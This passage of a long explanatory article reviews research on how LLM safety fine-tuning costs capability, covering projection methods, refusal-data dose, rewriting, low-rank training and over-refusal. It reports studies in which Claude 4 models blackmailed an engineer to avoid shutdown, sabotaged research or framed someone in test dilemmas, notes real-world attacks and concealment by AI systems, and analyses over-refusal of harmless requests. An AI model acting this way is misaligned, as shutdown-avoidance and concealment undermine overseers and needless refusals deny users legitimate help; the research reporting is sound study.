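This condition protects the full output of each layer for steps of any size, whereas OGPSA protects only two overall losses, and only for small steps. But real inputs are rarely exactly zero in any direction, so NSPO counts a direction as unused if the inputs extend along it by less than a small threshold, which makes the protection approximate.

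Niu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning, using a separate moderation model to score the responses. They compared NSPO with eight other training methods, and the table shows three of those eight for Qwen. SORRY-Bench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests, and their figures are rates of harmful answers, so lower is better. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those in a standard set.

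| Version of Qwen | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | MATH | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 41.9% | 13.8% | 74.8% | 81.7% | 94.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 38.0% | 32.3% | 44.6% | 75.3% | 57.0% |
| W-DOOR | 15.0% | 0.5% | 37.2% | 57.9% | 76.0% |
| BFPO | 34.3% | 11.3% | 74.6% | 83.9% | 95.2% |
| NSPO | 19.5% | 0.5% | 75.1% | 82.0% | 94.3% |

W-DOOR and NSPO made Qwen about equally safe on these two tests, but W-DOOR halved Qwen's MATH score, while NSPO left it unchanged within the margin of error. With NSPO, none of the seven capability scores fell by more than 0.04 points. BFPO, which trains on general data as well as safety data, also preserved capability but improved safety much less. A large capability loss doesn't guarantee a gain in safety, since SafeRLHF caused such a loss and more than doubled the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench.

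Llama's performance fell a little more with NSPO. Its AlpacaEval score dropped from 96.2% to 93.2%, slightly more than the 2.67% that Niu and colleagues give as the largest drop, and most of the other changes were below one point. Its rate of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench fell by about half, from 34.2% to 16.8%.

These methods differ in their data and training algorithms as well as in how they protect capability, but a second experiment by Niu and colleagues isolates the effect of the projection. They ran the same reinforcement learning with no constraint, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model's output probabilities, and with the projection in place of the penalty. The unconstrained model became safe but lost a good deal of capability. The penalty prevented most of that loss, but also most of the gain in safety. With the projection, the model became safe and kept its capability.

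In two-dimensional plots of the weights, NSPO moved them further than either of the other runs did. Such plots can distort distances, but if these are roughly right, NSPO doesn't protect capability by changing the weights less. A large change can preserve capability if it is in the right direction.

In the theory, a method that confines training to directions outside the capability subspace would lose no capability at any value of the tax rate τ. The small capability losses with NSPO therefore don't show that τ is far below 1 in current models, although Young cites them as a sign that it is. A high τ would instead reduce the gain in safety, because the gain available without losing capability is B√(1 − τ). Even at τ = 0.36, 80% of the maximum gain would remain. To estimate τ, researchers would have to measure how much the projection reduces the safety gain for a shift of the same size.

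### What is left of the first two premises

The premise that safety training and useful abilities share machinery is only partly right. Plain safety training often damages useful abilities, and protecting a particular ability's gradient partly prevents the damage, so the two must overlap. But the overlap is far from complete, because NSPO made these models safer while avoiding the directions that useful tasks depend on.

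The premise that safety fine-tuning can't be selective looks much weaker. At least in two models of 7–8 billion weights, and for the abilities tested, the lack of selectivity comes mostly from crude methods. Tacrolimus can't be adjusted to spare the T cells needed against influenza, but a developer can compute which changes to the weights would disturb mathematics and leave those out.

NSPO still involves some trade-off between capability and safety. When Niu and colleagues increased the protected examples from 500 to 2,000, capability improved and safety worsened, because more examples leave fewer unused directions for safety training. A model that had to preserve every useful ability might have few such directions left. The best results came from protecting a mixture of subjects, so the choice of examples matters as well as the number.

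The tests also favoured the methods. NSPO's protected mathematics examples came from the same dataset as GSM8K, one of the benchmarks. The two knowledge tests were less closely related to the protected examples, and Llama lost 0.7 points on the harder one. Nobody has shown that an unprotected and quite different ability, such as translation into a rare language, would be preserved as well. None of NSPO's seven safety tests measures how often the model refuses harmless requests, so part of the apparent safety gain could be excess caution.

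Evidence from other kinds of safety training supports the same conclusion. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and data, trained a model for about 30 minutes and used the benchmark results to improve its next attempt. The best methods for each behaviour greatly reduced it and largely preserved general capability. The improvements carried over to a benchmark that the agents hadn't used and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

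The agents were looking for methods that improved safety without lowering capability, so their best results show what is possible, not how much ordinary safety training lowers capability. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says the fixes caused no degradation, a stronger claim than the research report's "largely preserving". Anthropic also notes that the experiments did not test whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

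### When safety training is too narrow

Safety fine-tuning can fail to suppress the unwanted behaviour in situations its training data doesn't cover, whereas immunosuppressive drugs suppress too much.

Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data. They measured how often each copy took the harmful action in three such dilemmas, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

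| Training data | Tokens | Rate of harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The similar dilemmas closely copied the test, but training on examples that showed only good behaviour had little effect. Adding ethical reasoning to the examples nearly eliminated the problem on the test. But training on the close copies didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the model much safer than it was.

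The advice conversations worked better. In them, a user faces the dilemma and the model only advises, so the data looks quite unlike the test. The model trained on them did best on the audits' overall measure of misaligned behaviour. This result depended heavily on the content of the replies. The rate of harmful action was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model.

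The released models followed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose safety training used the broader methods.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original problem mainly to gaps in what the safety training covered. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, while in the dilemmas the model acted as an agent with tools such as email. They suggest that in this unfamiliar setting it relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. Two results support this explanation. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training also reduced the misbehaviour faster when ordinary safety conversations included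 descriptions of tools, even though the tools were useless for the requests.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings. Lindsey says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the team's judgement about its own company's models, and Lindsey gives it as a reason for the team's choice of work. Lindsey also mentions unwanted behaviour outside the laboratory by Claude and other systems, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

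Safety training can make a model safer in only a narrow range of situations and still damage its abilities broadly. Training a model on refusals might make it worse at following a word limit as a chatbot and still leave it willing to blackmail someone as an email agent. Kutasov and colleagues measured misbehaviour but not general capability, so their experiments don't show how often these two problems occur together.

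The two-input layer suggests a common explanation. NSPO can avoid damaging algebra because algebra doesn't use certain inputs to a layer. Similarly, safety training on conversations could fail to change an agent's behaviour if the agent's work doesn't use the inputs that the training relied on. Restricting safety training to inputs that ordinary work doesn't use might narrow its effect further, since a harmful task given to an agent can look much like ordinary work. This is an inference, which researchers could test by giving an NSPO-trained model the blackmail dilemmas.

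When training works only in situations like its examples, developers have a reason to train more, because the obvious response to a missed situation is to add examples of it. In Anthropic's experiments, training on 3 million tokens of advice achieved the same result as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas. If the harm to useful abilities rises with the amount of training, the advice data would also do less harm.

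## How the loss grows with the dose

The analogy's third premise is that harm to wanted behaviour rises with the dose. Doctors measure a dose of tacrolimus by weight, but researchers could measure a dose of safety fine-tuning by the number of examples, the number of passes over them, the size of each training step, or how far the model moves from the reference model. Two training runs can match on one of these measures and differ widely on another.

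### Two datasets at the same dose

Huang and colleagues trained one copy of s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal's short refusals and another on SafeChain's long, reasoned ones, making five passes over 1,000 examples for each copy.

| Version of s1.1-32B | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8 |
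| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal lowered the harmful score by twice as many points as SafeChain, but it reduced accuracy by more than four times as much. The model ended up worse on all three tests than the ordinary Qwen model that s1.1-32B came from, so DirectRefusal did more than undo the reasoning training. After seeing a one-line thought 5,000 times in training, the model may have begun to cut its reasoning short or refuse mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues don't report how long it reasoned on the tests or how often it refused, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from lost ability and how much from shorter reasoning or refusals.

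The SafeChain copy trained on more text but lost less, which already makes the amount of data a doubtful measure of dose.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models, using only GPQA to measure capability.

| Model | Version | GPQA | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek32B | Reference model | 55.6% | 50.7 |
| | After SafeChain | 54.5% | 42.1 |
| | After DirectRefusal | 40.4% | 6.3 |
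| LIMO32B | Reference model | 49.5% | 29.5 |
| | After SafeChain | 41.4% | 30.5 |
| | After DirectRefusal | 34.8% | 1.2 |

DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's score by only one point, but made it only slightly safer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the drop was small because another DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's responses, so they resembled what DeepSeek32B would have written. LIMO32B lost eight points with SafeChain and became no safer.

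These losses conflict with *SafeChain*, the paper that introduced the dataset. Its abstract reports that two models trained on the dataset kept their performance on six reasoning benchmarks. The results may differ because Huang and colleagues used only harmful requests. The full dataset also contains harmless prompts (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*), which may have protected the models' other abilities.

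### From 10 examples to 1,000

Huang and colleagues tested only one dose of each dataset, so their results can't show whether a larger dose does more harm. Xie and colleagues trained copies of the smaller s1.1-7B on 100, 300 and 600 examples from DirectRefusal, and accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with 600.

They don't say which test these figures come from, but it was probably MATH500. In a companion experiment, the same measure reached 66.4%, higher than the reference model's average over all four of their tests (57.8%), so it is unlikely to be an average. They also took the answers they compared in both experiments from MATH500, and every accuracy they report is a possible score out of 500. If this is right, their main results supply two more points:

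| DirectRefusal examples | MATH500 | Further loss per 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.4% | |
| 100 | 56.6% | 2.5 points |
| 600 | 16.4% | 0.8 points |
| 1,000 | 10.2% | 0.2 points |

The loss grows with each increase in the number of examples, and the first hundred cause the most loss per example. It grows more slowly after that, partly because the score has little further to fall. More examples also meant more training steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of new examples from that of longer training.

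In a companion experiment, Xie and colleagues fixed the total at 600 examples and varied the share that the model had rewritten in its own words. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with no rewritten examples to 66.4% when all were rewritten. The 29.0% doesn't match the first experiment, where the largest dose was also 600 examples with none rewritten, but the score was 16.4%.

On a test of 500 problems, that is a difference of 63 correct answers, far too many to come from chance in the choice of problems. Xie and colleagues don't explain the difference. The two runs may have used different random samples of DirectRefusal, presented them in a different order, or differed in some setting. With one run at each dose, an individual score could be off by a dozen points or more, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. The general direction is more certain, because the 40-point fall and the 37-point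 recovery are each about three times as large as the discrepancy.

Making a model safer takes much less data. Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on only ten examples from each of three datasets. Two of these are STAR-1, which has long reasoning that cites safety policies, and R1-ACT, in which the model explicitly judges whether a request is harmful. The table gives the average percentage of safe replies on three sets of harmful requests.

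| Dataset | No training | 10 examples | Full dataset (about 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 38.3% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| STAR-1 | 38.3% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| R1-ACT | 38.3% | 88.4% | 98.4% |

Training on ten examples produced at least 83% of the improvement that the full dataset did. Ten examples can't have taught the model what is harmful across so many subjects, so the model must already have contained that knowledge and the examples only triggered its use. Xie and colleagues didn't report reasoning scores for these models, so the loss from ten examples is unknown, though it might have been small. The models also refused many harmless requests.

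Older experiments found that even large amounts of safety data can do little harm when mixed with enough ordinary data. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained six versions on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding between 0% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. According to *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), the safety data did not significantly affect helpfulness. Helpfulness is not the same as accuracy on hard problems, so a loss of reasoning ability could have gone unnoticed. In its own experiments, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* found that adding some safety data to ordinary instructions did not reduce general capability, though adding too much made models overly cautious.

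The choice of examples also affects how many a developer needs. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) reports that the best safety results took at least 60,000 examples, but that about 13,000 were enough when the researchers balanced the types of harmful request. Adding more examples of one type eventually stopped improving safety on another.

### Why safety can improve before much damage occurs

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, analyse a simple linear model that helps to explain why ten examples could be enough for safety while the damage keeps growing at 600. The useful task depends on one set of inputs and the safety task on another, so the two don't compete directly. But the safety data contains faint random noise in the inputs that the useful task needs. The correct safety answer doesn't depend on this noise, so training slowly shrinks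 the weights on those inputs towards zero. Xue and Mirzasoleiman prove that if full training continues to the end, the model learns the safety task perfectly but completely forgets the useful one.

Their proof concerns only the end of training, but the same equations also describe the path to it. If s is the strength of the safety signal, σ the strength of the noise and η the learning rate, then after t steps

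share of safety error remaining ≈ (1 − 2ηs²)²ᵗ

share of useful task forgotten ≈ [1 − (1 − 2ησ²)ᵗ]²

Both shares are in units of squared error. Suppose that s is 1, σ is 0.1 and η is 0.05:

| Steps | Safety error remaining | Useful task forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 0.01% |
| 50 | less than 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 500 | almost none | 15% |
| 1,000 | almost none | 40% |
| 5,000 | almost none | 99% |

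Training beyond 50 steps barely improves safety and does a great deal of harm.

A language model isn't linear, and the gradients of its tasks do overlap, so these numbers don't predict when a real model will start to lose ability. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, 100 examples were enough to cause a loss of about 25 points. But in the simple model, harm can rise steadily with dose even if safety and capability rely on entirely separate inputs, so a rising loss doesn't by itself prove that they rely on the same mechanisms.

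### Distribution shift

Training a model on a refusal in an unfamiliar style produces large corrections because the model gives the refusal's tokens low probabilities. Many of these corrections have nothing to do with refusing. For example, if a model gives each token of a 100-token refusal a probability of 0.8, the total loss is about 22. If the same refusal is written in another model's style and each token gets a probability of 0.3, the loss is about 120. The decision to refuse is the same, but training on the second version also pushes the model to change its vocabulary, sentence structure and way of reasoning.

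A model's distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to possible texts. Distribution shift here means that training moves these probabilities away from the reference model's, including on tasks unrelated to safety. Xie and colleagues propose that this shift causes most of the safety tax, and that developers can reduce it by starting from text close to what the model would write itself.

To produce such text, they asked s1.1-7B to rephrase the reasoning and the answer in each safety example. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the rewriting task, they used the original text instead. Some changes were small, such as "I should not answer this question!" becoming "For safety, I must not answer this question." They then trained the model on either the original or the rewritten data, with the same settings.

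| Dataset | Version | Average reasoning score | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| DirectRefusal | original | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| | rewritten | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | original | 40.7% | 98.4% |
| | rewritten | 44.1% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | original | 21.1% | 98.4% |
| | rewritten | 42.3% | 98.4% |

With rewritten data, the loss fell from 39 points to 9 on DirectRefusal and from 37 to 16 on R1-ACT. The improvement on STAR-1 was much smaller. On the larger s1.1-32B, training on DirectRefusal cut the average reasoning score from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original data and to 60.1% with the rewritten data. Rewriting DirectRefusal somewhat weakened the models against WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. The larger model's safety score there was 82.0% with the rewritten data, compared with 91.6% with the original.

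The original and rewritten data differ in variety as well as familiarity. Every original DirectRefusal example has the same thought, while the rewrites can vary. In Palit and colleagues' theory of forgetting, training on answers of a single kind shifts every old memory in the same direction, so variety alone might explain part of the recovery. Researchers could test this by having a different model paraphrase the data, which would add variety without making the text more familiar.

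Xie and colleagues' direct evidence for distribution shift is weaker than it looks. They compared each trained model's MATH500 answers with the reference model's, using measures of shared wording and meaning, and found that similarity fell with accuracy. But a model that refuses a mathematics problem will score badly on both accuracy and similarity. They attribute the low overlap in wording to models repeating refusal phrases from the training data. If the models did this on MATH500, the refusals hid much of their ability, and a different prompt or a little retraining might recover it.

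Fu and colleagues argue that training on text familiar to the model solves only part of the problem. Safety examples the model wrote itself, as in *ThinkSafe* (2026), are still fixed before training starts, so they may not correct the points at which the model begins to go wrong. In Fu and colleagues' method, the model writes a new answer to each request during training. A frozen copy of the model, given an added safety instruction, provides its own probabilities for each next token, and training moves the model's probabilities towards them. Where the two already agree, training changes almost nothing.

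They measured the disagreement on 500 harmful requests with a very small model. It peaked within the first ten tokens of the response and faded after about thirty. Ordinary supervised training weights every token equally, so most of a long refusal adds to the dose without helping the model decide whether to refuse. *EOPSA* (2026) also reports that the training signal is concentrated, with about 80% of it in about 8% of the tokens. It attributes damage to general abilities partly to style changes in the other tokens. In tests on five reasoning models, Fu and colleagues' method balanced safety and reasoning better than *ThinkSafe*'s approach, and the advantage persisted when they changed the amount of training data.

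If the shift causes the harm, then distance from the reference model should be a better measure of dose than the number of examples. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this outside safety training. They measured distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σᵧ π₀(y | x) ln [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model assigns to response y, and π(y | x) is the trained model's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the trained model assigns less probability to responses that were likely under the original.

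Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to answer an image of an even digit with any even digit, and an odd digit with any odd digit, so many sets of labels were equally correct. Supervised training on an arbitrary set of correct labels moved the network further from its starting point than reinforcement learning, which rewarded any correct answer, and made it forget more of an earlier task, classifying clothing. When the researchers instead chose the correct labels closest to the network's original answers, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Distance from the starting point explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in language models trained on mathematics, science and tool use.

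*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. The size of the weight change is even less informative. Shenfeld and colleagues found that larger weight changes did not consistently come with more forgetting, which fits the earlier finding that NSPO moved the weights further than other methods but preserved capability.

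### Moving along the trade-off curve and shifting it

A trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, shows the best capability obtainable at each level of safety with a given set of methods. To draw one, researchers train many copies of a model with different settings, plot each copy's safety against its capability, and discard any copy if another is better on one measure and no worse on the other. They would discard LIMO32B after SafeChain, for example, because the reference model was slightly safer and also better at GPQA.

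Raising the dose of safety training usually makes a model safer but less capable, and lowering it does the opposite. A better training method reduces capability less for the same level of safety. If a new method reduces capability less but also produces less safety, a developer can't tell whether it is better or just has the effect of a lower dose without testing the old method at a lower dose.

By this standard, rewriting R1-ACT shifted the curve, because the reasoning score doubled and the average safety score stayed the same. The result for DirectRefusal is less clear, since safety fell by three points. But rewriting the data preserved more ability than using a sixth as many original examples. A model trained on 600 rewritten examples scored 66.4% on what was probably MATH500, compared with 56.6% for one trained on 100 original examples.

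Researchers drew such curves before reasoning models existed. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to be more helpful and harmless. They repeatedly sampled several responses, kept the one that a reward model scored highest, and trained the model on it. As training raised the reward, scores on translation and reading comprehension declined steadily, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

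Lin and colleagues then compared ways to limit the loss of capability, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, and low-rank training. These methods all reduced the loss but also lowered the reward. Averaging the weights from before and after training gave nearly the best capability at each level of reward, and using a different averaging ratio for each third of the model's layers improved on that. They say that even their best method did not eliminate the loss.

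More recent results with low-rank training are better. Instead of changing a whole matrix of weights W, the developer trains two thin matrices B and A and adds their product:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have, and α sets its size. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, a rank-1 change has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million.

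Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B at rank 16 on the rewritten DirectRefusal data. Its safety score rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and its average reasoning score was 59.2%, slightly above the reference model's 57.8%. This run made 15 passes over the data, compared with five in full training, but its learning rate was a fifth as large, so smaller steps may explain part of the gain.

The same low-rank method with the original data left the model's scores on all three sets of harmful requests identical to the reference model's. This is odd, because unfamiliar text should produce larger corrections than familiar text, and full training on the original data had a huge effect. Something may have gone wrong in the low-rank run. That wouldn't affect the result with rewritten data, but it makes the comparison between the two hard to trust.

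Xue and Mirzasoleiman got low-rank training to work with the original DirectRefusal data. They trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights and tested them after each of five passes of full training and ten of low-rank training. Even rank-1 training made the models about as safe as full training did, and they kept most of their accuracy in mathematics, science and programming. The largest model lost a little accuracy in programming, and the smallest improved on several tests. The changes from full training had an effective rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers, so they spanned many more directions than safety seemed to need.

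Low-rank training doesn't always help. In the earlier comparison with OGPSA, it damaged Llama more than full training did, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that it gave a poor trade-off on a small model without reasoning training. Their theory suggests why. If the chosen rank exceeds what safety requires by Δ, the loss on the useful task is at most about

C × Δ / D

where C is the loss from forgetting the task completely and D measures how many directions the task is spread across. With one surplus direction, a task with a D of 118.5 loses less than 1%, but one with a D of 1.2 could lose 83%. Xue and Mirzasoleiman think that reasoning is spread widely and that following instructions is more concentrated. That would fit Llama's especially large loss on IFEval, but they did not measure D in a real language model.

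*SAVeR²*, from November 2026, proposes a way to avoid the loss during reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues mix safety and reasoning problems, remove the part of each safety update that conflicts with reasoning, and choose the reasoning problems that conflict least with safety. They trained DeepSeek reasoning models of several sizes and tested them on mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

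| Model size (weights) | Capability before | Capability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9% | 47.4% | 31.0% | 82.7% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% | 64.8% | 44.0% | 92.8% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 94.3% |

The averages barely changed, but some individual scores fell. The 7-billion-weight model dropped from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and the 14-billion-weight model lost three points on MMLU. Sun and colleagues also trained the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1. Its score fell from 86.6% to 85.3% on MMLU, the only capability test they reported for it in their main results.

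Their theory explains how some loss can remain. After N steps with a constant learning rate η and updates of length d, the tax on the reasoning objective is at most

(L/2) × N × η² × d²

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. Doubling the number of steps doubles this limit. If the developer also halves the learning rate, the total distance travelled can be the same as before, but the limit is half as large. Many small steps are therefore a safer way to give the same dose than a few large ones, at least when the developer protects reasoning at every step.

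Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, but Sun and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning. Standard reinforcement learning with a single safety reward lowered average capability by 0.9 to 3.8 points across the three smaller models, far less than DirectRefusal had lowered it in other models. Supervised training on STAR-1 lowered the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model's score by 4 points, whereas in Xie and colleagues' experiment the same dataset lowered s1.1-7B's by 17. The tests and training settings differed, but the difference in losses is a reason not to treat 1,000 examples as the same dose for every model.

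### Is there a therapeutic window?

The third premise holds for full supervised training on DirectRefusal, where more examples did more damage. It isn't a general rule for safety fine-tuning, because the kind of data and the training method can change the loss as much as the amount of data does.

When s1.1-7B was trained on the original DirectRefusal data, ten examples produced most of the gain in safety, and 100 had probably already lowered its MATH500 score by 25 points. Any therapeutic window for full training therefore lies below 100 examples, unless the developer can accept that large a loss in reasoning. To find it, researchers would need to measure both safety and reasoning at doses such as 5, 10, 20 and 50 examples, with several random samples at each dose.

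The window is much wider with rewritten data and low-rank training, since Xie and colleagues found no loss on average after 15 passes. They didn't increase the dose until harm appeared, so we don't know the window's upper limit. For LIMO32B and SafeChain, Huang and colleagues tested only one dose, which was outside any window because it did harm without making the model safer.

A doctor who adjusts a patient's dose can't return the patient to last month's condition if the change goes badly, but a developer can save a copy of the model after each pass, test them all and release the best. Xue and Mirzasoleiman drew their curves by saving and testing copies this way. During training, KL divergence could serve as something like a tacrolimus trough level, since a developer can calculate it without running every capability test. Like the trough level, it measures how far the treatment has gone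 and only roughly predicts the harm.

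## Refusal of harmless requests

Most of the losses described so far were lower test scores. Safety fine-tuning can also cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests it could answer.

### When a refusal is a mistake

Researchers usually measure over-refusal as the share of a set of harmless requests that a model refuses. The result depends on which responses they count as refusals and which requests they count as harmless.

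Some replies neither refuse nor help. If someone asks how to blow up a balloon, a model might only give advice about handling balloons safely. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) counts partial refusals and overcautious replies as refusals. A program that searches for stock phrases such as "I cannot" would miss many of these replies.

Deciding which requests are harmless is harder. The balloon question is harmless whoever asks it, but "how does this persistence mechanism work?", a question about how malware survives a restart, could come from someone removing the malware or someone writing it. If harmlessness depends on the asker's purpose, refusing is over-refusal only in the first case, even though the model receives the same words in both. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) calls such requests dual-use.

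A stricter definition avoids this problem. A request is harmless if a full answer would do negligible harm whoever received it, which is true of XSTest's harmless prompts. Refusing a dual-use request outright counts as over-refusal if a useful partial answer would have been safe. For example, a model over-refuses if it won't explain in general terms how malware survives a restart, but not if it withholds working code. A defender who needed the code still loses something, and that loss belongs in a separate count.

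### Cues that harmful and harmless requests share

Suppose a model is trained to refuse a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. Only the fakery is objectionable, but the request also contains the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video", so the model can learn to associate those with refusal too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these harmless cues refusal triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

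To test the idea, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove the harm and keep everything else. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which seldom refuses anything. It refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests before training and all of them after training on harmful requests alone. When the training also included ordinary requests with four times the weight, it refused 71% of the rewritten requests, but only 45% of loose paraphrases, which were further from the training data because they dropped details such as the filing cabinet.

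Their remedy is to train the model to answer harmless requests built from these cues. They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers.

| Result for Llama 3 | Before training | With ordinary examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless look-alikes refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
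| Mathematics problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples worked far better despite being so few, though the model also gave more harmful answers with them. In the paper's results, the model still refused more often than before training on all five harmless test sets, although the paper's text describes refusals as lower than before. The examples also had to match closely. When Xue and colleagues used versions with one detail dropped, the model refused 54.6% of everyday requests, almost as many as with Alpaca.

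Refusing 96% of GSM8K would also show up as a large safety tax on that test. Shared cues don't easily explain why the model refused so many math problems, which don't resemble harmful requests. The training settings probably contributed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* used a similar mixture, with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful requests, but its models refused only 21–34% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

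Kim and Kim found that the wording of the refusals also matters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 ordinary examples and the same 256 harmful requests each time, changing only the responses to the harmful ones.

| Training response to harmful requests | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then the reason | 39% | 2% |
| Stock refusal alone | 48% | 2% |
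| Reason, then stock refusal | 60% | 4% |
| Reason alone | 71% | 6% |
| Reason alone, naming the requested act | 80% | 5% |

A response in the last group might explain that counterfeiting money is illegal, without any apology or "I can't help with that". Writing that explanation requires the model to use the content of the request, whereas a stock refusal fits any request that sounds dangerous. Over-refusal fell from 61% to 20%, even though the amount of harmful data was the same in every row. Average scores on six capability tests differed by less than a point between models trained on the reason alone and models trained on the refusal with its reason. For Mistral 7B, the share of harmless prompts answered likewise rose from 49% to 83%.

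### How refusal spreads to similar prompts

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives a mathematical account of why look-alikes suffer most. When a training step teaches the model to refuse prompt x, the probability of refusing another prompt x′ changes by an amount roughly proportional to their similarity:

ΔP(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how closely the gradients for prompts x and x′ align. It is large if the weight changes that alter the answer to x also alter the answer to x′. In samples of 25 prompts of each kind, K between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes was high at the start of safety fine-tuning and stayed high throughout. The model learned to refuse without learning to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Partway through training, the probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms rose to about 10%.

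The paper's remedy adds a training stage before ordinary safety fine-tuning. This stage takes 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, along with 500 harmful prompts, and pushes the two groups' representations apart in a middle layer while the later layers stay fixed. On OR-Bench, the share of harmless prompts answered rose from 34% to 71% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 59% to 85% for Llama 3 8B, while safety fell by one or two points. The gains on XSTest were also large, but OR-Bench is the fairer test because the 250 harmless training prompts came from XSTest.

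This remedy may reduce one problem while causing another. Llama's accuracy fell from 45% to 39% on OpenBookQA, a science test, and from 56% to 51% on the harder part of ARC, another science test. Qwen lost three points on OpenBookQA but gained eight on the harder part of ARC. Pushing representations apart can apparently disrupt knowledge that the model needs for other tasks.

One might expect that simply training a model to answer the look-alikes would be enough. The same paper tried adding XSTest's harmless prompts to the safety data, and on OR-Bench this helped Qwen but not Llama. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer an explanation. For a harmless look-alike, let g_refuse be the gradient of the loss for a refusal and g_help the gradient for a helpful answer. If ḡ is the average gradient from the harmful examples, a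 small training step on those examples changes the model's log-odds of refusing the look-alike by about

η (g_refuse − g_help) · ḡ

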